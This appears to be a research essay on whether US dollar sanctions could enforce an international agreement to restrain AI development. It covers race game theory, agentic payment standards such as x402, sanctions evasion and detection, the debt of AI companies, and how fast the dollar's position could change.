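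They illustrate the idea with scores. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two scores, which conflicts with their explanation.) If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even weak inspections might provide that much confidence, in which case there would be little need for sanctions.

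The result depends on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone scored 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it scored 12, racing would be better however much the two states trusted each other, and only penalties could make them hold back.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine this question with a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They find that both states will hold back only if they believe losing control would be very harmful compared with the benefits of winning. Each is more tempted to race when the two are nearly level, but a state that is clearly ahead may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so either situation seems possible.

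Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause are limited, although they point to growing concern among experts and the public. Political leaders seem less concerned so far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which leaves room for an agreement based on mutual restraint.

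Katzke and Futerman still rely on a form of enforcement, since they expect the danger of war to discourage cheating. Two leading powers also have a simpler penalty available. If one catches the other cheating, it can leave the agreement and resume its own program, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains. This takes away much of what the cheater hoped to gain and doesn't require banks to cooperate.

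Shared fear and the threat to resume the race would work less well against a small state or a company. Its leaders might think the danger is exaggerated, or expect to sell the technology before anything went wrong. The United States and China would also be unlikely to abandon their agreement over one violator with a few thousand chips. They would have a strong reason to stop the violator together, and its banks would probably lose far more from dollar sanctions than it could pay them.

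## Whether dollar leverage would last in an economy transformed by AI

An AI agreement might have to work for decades, and AI could change the economy that gives dollar sanctions their force. If software made most purchases and automated factories made most goods, banks might need their dollar accounts more than they do now, or hardly at all. Nobody has observed such an economy, so claims on both sides are arguments and forecasts.

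### Selling AI in dollars

One case for lasting leverage compares AI with oil. Since the 1970s, oil exporters have mostly priced in dollars, so importers have needed dollars, and exporters have put much of their income into American assets. An article in Project Syndicate (2026), republished by AMRO, an organization that monitors East Asian economies, describes how AI could create a similar loop:

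1. Companies around the world buy computing power and AI services from American firms, which bill in dollars.
2. The companies' AI agents order supplies and pay for them in dollar stablecoins.
3. The firms that issue the stablecoins buy US government debt to back them.

Agarwala (2026), in *The Monetary Order of the AI Age*, calls this the "compute-dollar" and cites a startup in Lagos that pays Amazon in dollars for cloud computing. But cloud companies already let many customers pay in local currency. The sums are also small compared with the dollar's other uses. According to 中财网's *AI繁荣既是美元挚友也是最大风险* (2026), forecasters expect $1.12 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027. CHIPS moves nearly twice that much on an average day, though much of its traffic comes from financial trades.

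The nationality of the companies selling AI services may matter more than the currency they are paid in. An American cloud company has to obey OFAC even if its customer pays in naira, so a country that ran its hospitals and factories on American AI would be vulnerable to US sanctions whatever happened to the dollar.

AI has also drawn foreign savings into the United States. Foreigners held about $25 trillion of American shares at the end of September 2026, twice as much as three years earlier, and were buying more than $1 trillion a year, net of sales. The increase is partly due to rising share prices, but it still means foreign investors have more property that OFAC could freeze.

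Many writers think the dollar's network effects would survive almost anything. Paul Blustein, who wrote a history of the dollar, told an audience in 2025 that only "catastrophic missteps" could end the dollar's dominance, such as making bitcoin legal tender in the United States (Austin (2025)).

### Detection and forgery

AI could help investigators find a violator's payments. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) describes software that recognizes when several records refer to the same person, address or phone, and maps the links between accounts. If ten trading companies in Dubai shared one phone number, the software could connect them long before a human investigator did.

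Banks also use AI to reduce false alarms, which could be even more valuable. Suppose that 63 of the roughly 632,000 payments CHIPS handles each day helped a violator, and that screening software caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Staff would have to find 57 real cases among more than 6,300 false alarms. If better software cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about one alert in 12 would be real, instead of one in 112.

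Forgers have the same technology. The Treasury reports that criminals have laundered the proceeds of fraud through bank accounts opened with false identities, which they probably made with generative AI. Front companies could open accounts this way too. Many of the companies that Washington sanctioned for helping Russia did not have a website. AI could cheaply give such companies a convincing one, along with a fake list of employees and years of fake business letters.

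Evaders may have the advantage with payments, because they need only one careless bank. The Treasury notes that small banks may not be able to afford the new tools, and that compliance staff struggle to justify decisions when they cannot see how the software produced them. Investigators probably have the advantage with large chip purchases. Evaders can use AI to forge an invoice for 100,000 chips, but the chips still have to come from one of a few manufacturers.

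### Cheaper payment systems and fewer imports

AI makes software cheaper to write and run, including the software for payment systems outside the dollar, such as mBridge. Agarwala expects this to help split the world into currency blocs, but overstates what the technology can do in writing that a payment over mBridge would fall "entirely outside the enforcement perimeter" of American sanctions. A bank that used mBridge for a sanctioned customer could still lose its dollar accounts. Fear of that loss, not a lack of software, kept large Chinese banks from handling Russian payments in 2024.

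AI might do more for barter. A program with data on the needs of thousands of companies could find long chains of trades in which no two companies have to want each other's goods. For example, a Russian grain exporter could supply an Egyptian mill, an Egyptian fertilizer plant could supply an Indian farm company, and an Indian toolmaker could supply a Russian factory. If the shipments were equal in value, each country could settle its own companies' accounts in its own currency, and no money would have to cross a border.

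A rival system can weaken sanctions even if it is much worse than the dollar. Matteo Maggiori, one of the economists who modeled coercive power, said in *Matteo Maggiori on Geoeconomic Power & the U.S. Dollar's Role* (Singh 2026) that if China's share of international currency use reached 10%, a country the size of Russia or Brazil would have enough of an alternative.

Automation could also reduce a country's need for imports, so that it would lose less from a trade cutoff if robots made most of its goods. But it would need chips, minerals and machines to automate that much, and *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed and Chorev, 2026) argues that rapid progress in AI will frustrate governments that want to depend less on others. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers a future in which countries without frontier AI have almost no economic leverage,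 though it cautions that the real world may be more complicated. Automation might therefore protect the few countries that own advanced AI and leave the rest easier to pressure.

### When money is not the constraint

Sanctions work by making money harder to use, so they would lose force if AI developers were limited mainly by something other than money. If chips and electricity became scarce enough, suppliers might choose customers for political reasons or ask for access to AI models as payment. Control over chips would then matter more than control over bank accounts. Forethought already treats chips, data centers and access to frontier AI as the main bargaining tools for countries such as Britain and Japan. According to Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects countries that own frontier AI to pull further ahead of those that only buy it.

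So far, the AI boom has made credit scarcer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) found that AI investment is increasing demand for capital and may be raising interest rates worldwide. Developers that depend on borrowing may be easier to pressure through their lenders than they were a few years ago.

A government that expected a decisive lead might accept any financial loss. Suppose it expected sanctions to shrink its economy by 20%, the top of the American estimate for Iran before the 2015 deal, but thought a forbidden project had a 5% chance of making that economy ten times larger. Its expected gain would be 0.05 × 9, or 45% of current output, more than twice the loss. This calculation leaves out the risk that the project would end in disaster, and leaders might also fear losing power before it succeeded.

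Sanctions would be even weaker after the project succeeded. Forethought raises the possibility that the country with superintelligence could produce 99% of the world's output. All other countries together would then produce about 1%, so losing trade with them would do the leading country little harm.

### How AI agents pay in 2026

Companies have begun to give AI agents their own budgets, mostly to buy data, computing power and software tools. Four technical standards for these payments have appeared since 2025, and they serve different purposes, as Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) explains.

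| Standard | Purpose | Currency or token | Who could block a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AP2 (Google)** | Verifies that a user authorized an agent's purchase | Depends on the payment method | The bank, card network or token issuer |
| **ACP (OpenAI and Stripe)** | Lets people buy from merchants while talking to an AI assistant | Usually the merchant's currency, by card | The merchant, Stripe, the card network or a bank |
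| **MPP (Stripe and Tempo)** | Lets machines pay for online services | Stablecoins or cards | Stripe, the token issuer or the card network |
| **x402 (Coinbase)** | Lets software pay as part of a web request | Almost entirely the stablecoin USDC | The token issuer, the settlement company or the seller |

The best data are on x402, because its payments appear on public blockchains. Suppose an agent needs a set of share prices:

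1. It asks the seller's server for the data, and the server replies with a price of two cents.
2. The agent signs an instruction to pay two cents of USDC from its wallet.
3. A settlement company, called a facilitator, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
4. The server sends the data.

An AI agent can buy something through the x402 payment protocol without a person approving the purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, and that over 87% of them were for less than 10 cents.

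The amounts paid through x402 are tiny. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge 2026) found $52.7 million of payments across three blockchains since May 2025, averaging about 26 cents each. FinCEN's data on suspected Iranian shadow banking show about that much moving every two days. About half of the x402 money was probably not commerce, since that half included payments from addresses to themselves. Of the remaining $25.6 million, only 0.6% to 7.5% seemed to come from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. That share may be too low, because agents that keep buying the same service at the same price look like scripts.

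American companies could block nearly all of these payments. USDC accounted for 99.6% of their value, and its American issuer, Circle, can freeze tokens. Coinbase also controls Base, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), so it could probably delay or refuse transfers there. A violator could adapt the software to use a ruble or yuan token, but would need sellers willing to accept it.

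To block a payment, however, someone has to recognize the payer. Range, which sells compliance tools, complains that developers treat sanctions screening as something they can add later. Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small and too numerous for monitoring systems that banks designed for people. A violator could split a $1 million bill for computing power into four million payments of 25 cents, though the seller would still see the total. There is also little time to find and freeze a new wallet's money. In late 2025 the median new wallet held money for 73 days before it first paid for anything, according to Chainalysis, but by the third quarter of 2026 the wait was only 18 minutes.

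### AI debt

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI companies' financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than twice the previous year's total, and that their debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). The cloud companies often borrow through separate companies and guarantee the debt, so outsiders struggle to judge how much the cloud companies owe. If AI earned less than investors expected, losses could spread to other markets, including government bonds.

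Such a shock could weaken the dollar. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says that most foreigners who bought American shares during the boom did not protect themselves against a fall in the dollar, so they might rush to sell both the shares and their dollars (金融界's *阿波罗首席经济学家：若AI热潮退去 大跌的恐怕还有美元* (2026)). Erik Nelson, a currency strategist at Wells Fargo, was more reassuring in Wallstreetcn, noting that the dollar stayed strong for nearly two years after American technology shares peaked in March 2000, and fell only after company failures damaged the US credit market. By early December 2026 the Nasdaq 100 had dropped 15% from its October high, yet the dollar was close to its strongest level since early 2025.

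A cheaper dollar would not in itself weaken sanctions. A Malaysian bank that pays in dollars needs its New York account whatever the exchange rate, and in a panic it may need the account even more. In 2008 and March 2020, investors scrambled for dollars to repay their debts. The greater danger is that Washington might respond to a crisis by stopping foreigners from taking their money out. Maggiori thinks the dollar owes much of its reputation to the United States not having done this in 2008.

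Debt could also make Washington's threats less believable. Bessent would not risk the financial system over Iran. He would have even more reason to spare a large bank if markets were already fragile and the bank had lent heavily to AI companies.

### AI-enabled attacks on banks

The Bank of England also warned that more capable AI agents and open-weight models are making cyberattacks a bigger threat to financial stability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. An attack that shut down CHIPS or a large New York bank for several weeks would give foreign banks a strong reason to build backups. A state under sanctions for breaking an AI agreement might have both a motive for such an attack and an unusually capable model to carry it out.

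But smaller systems may be easier to attack. The hack of the Grinex exchange did more damage to Russia's A7A5 token than months of sanctions had. If AI made attacks much more common, banks might prefer the systems with the most money to spend on defense, many of which clear dollars.

### Decades, years and months

Reserve currencies have changed very slowly. Phenomenal World (2026) counts only one transition between leading international currencies in two centuries, from sterling to the dollar after the Second World War. By then, the American economy had been larger than Britain's for several decades.

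Payment networks can grow faster. CIPS began in 2015 and now handles about 6% as much money as CHIPS each day. Stablecoins grew from $205 billion in January 2025 to more than $317 billion by early 2026, according to Agarwala. Maggiori thinks that the yuan or another currency could plausibly reach 5 or 10% of global payments within five to ten years, and that frequent American coercion would encourage this.

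Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from months to decades away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a broader milestone, AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert surveyed expected it in 2050, assuming it comes this century.

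If the short forecasts are right, the dollar will almost certainly still dominate when the most dangerous training runs begin, but sanctions that take years to change a government's mind may work too late. Under the long forecasts, sanctions would have time to work, but other countries would also have 20 years or more to build alternatives to the dollar. If AI speeds up most other work, it might also speed up monetary change and shorten that period.

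### Observations that would test the arguments

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Network effects protect the dollar** | Banks with working alternatives still send most payments through New York | Banks move routine business to a rival without a crisis |
| **AI sales and investment strengthen the dollar** | Foreign companies pay a growing share of their AI bills in dollars or dollar tokens | Chinese developers win large foreign markets and bill in yuan |
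| **AI helps investigators more than evaders** | The Treasury finds front companies within weeks of their first payment | New front companies last longer than older ones did |
| **AI makes other payment systems good enough** | Large banks use them to serve sanctioned customers | Large banks keep refusing those customers |
| **Automation reduces the need for trade** | Imports shrink relative to output in the most automated countries | Those countries import more chips, minerals and machines |
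| **Compute becomes scarcer than credit** | Chipmakers turn away buyers who offer more money | Developers cancel projects because they cannot borrow |
| **A decisive lead outweighs any loss** | A government protects its AI project through a deep, sanctions-driven recession | A government gives up a leading project for sanctions relief |
| **Washington can control agents' payments** | USDC keeps its share as the amounts grow | Cloud companies accept tokens that no American company can freeze |
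| **An AI debt crisis would weaken sanctions** | Foreign banks close dollar accounts after a crash | Banks compete for dollars, as in 2008 |
| **Cyberattacks would push banks away from the dollar** | Banks leave after a long outage in New York and do not return | They return within weeks, or attackers do more damage to rival systems |

Commentators often look at reserves instead. Alicia García-Herrero told BeInCrypto that a dollar share of reserves below 55% by 2027, together with billion-dollar flows of central bank digital currencies, would mark a turning point. The share was 56.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so a fall of about 7% in the dollar's value would push it below her threshold even if no central bank sold any dollars. mBridge has already carried a single payment of $1.7 billion. Both conditions could be met while a bank in Kuala Lumpur still needed its account in New York.
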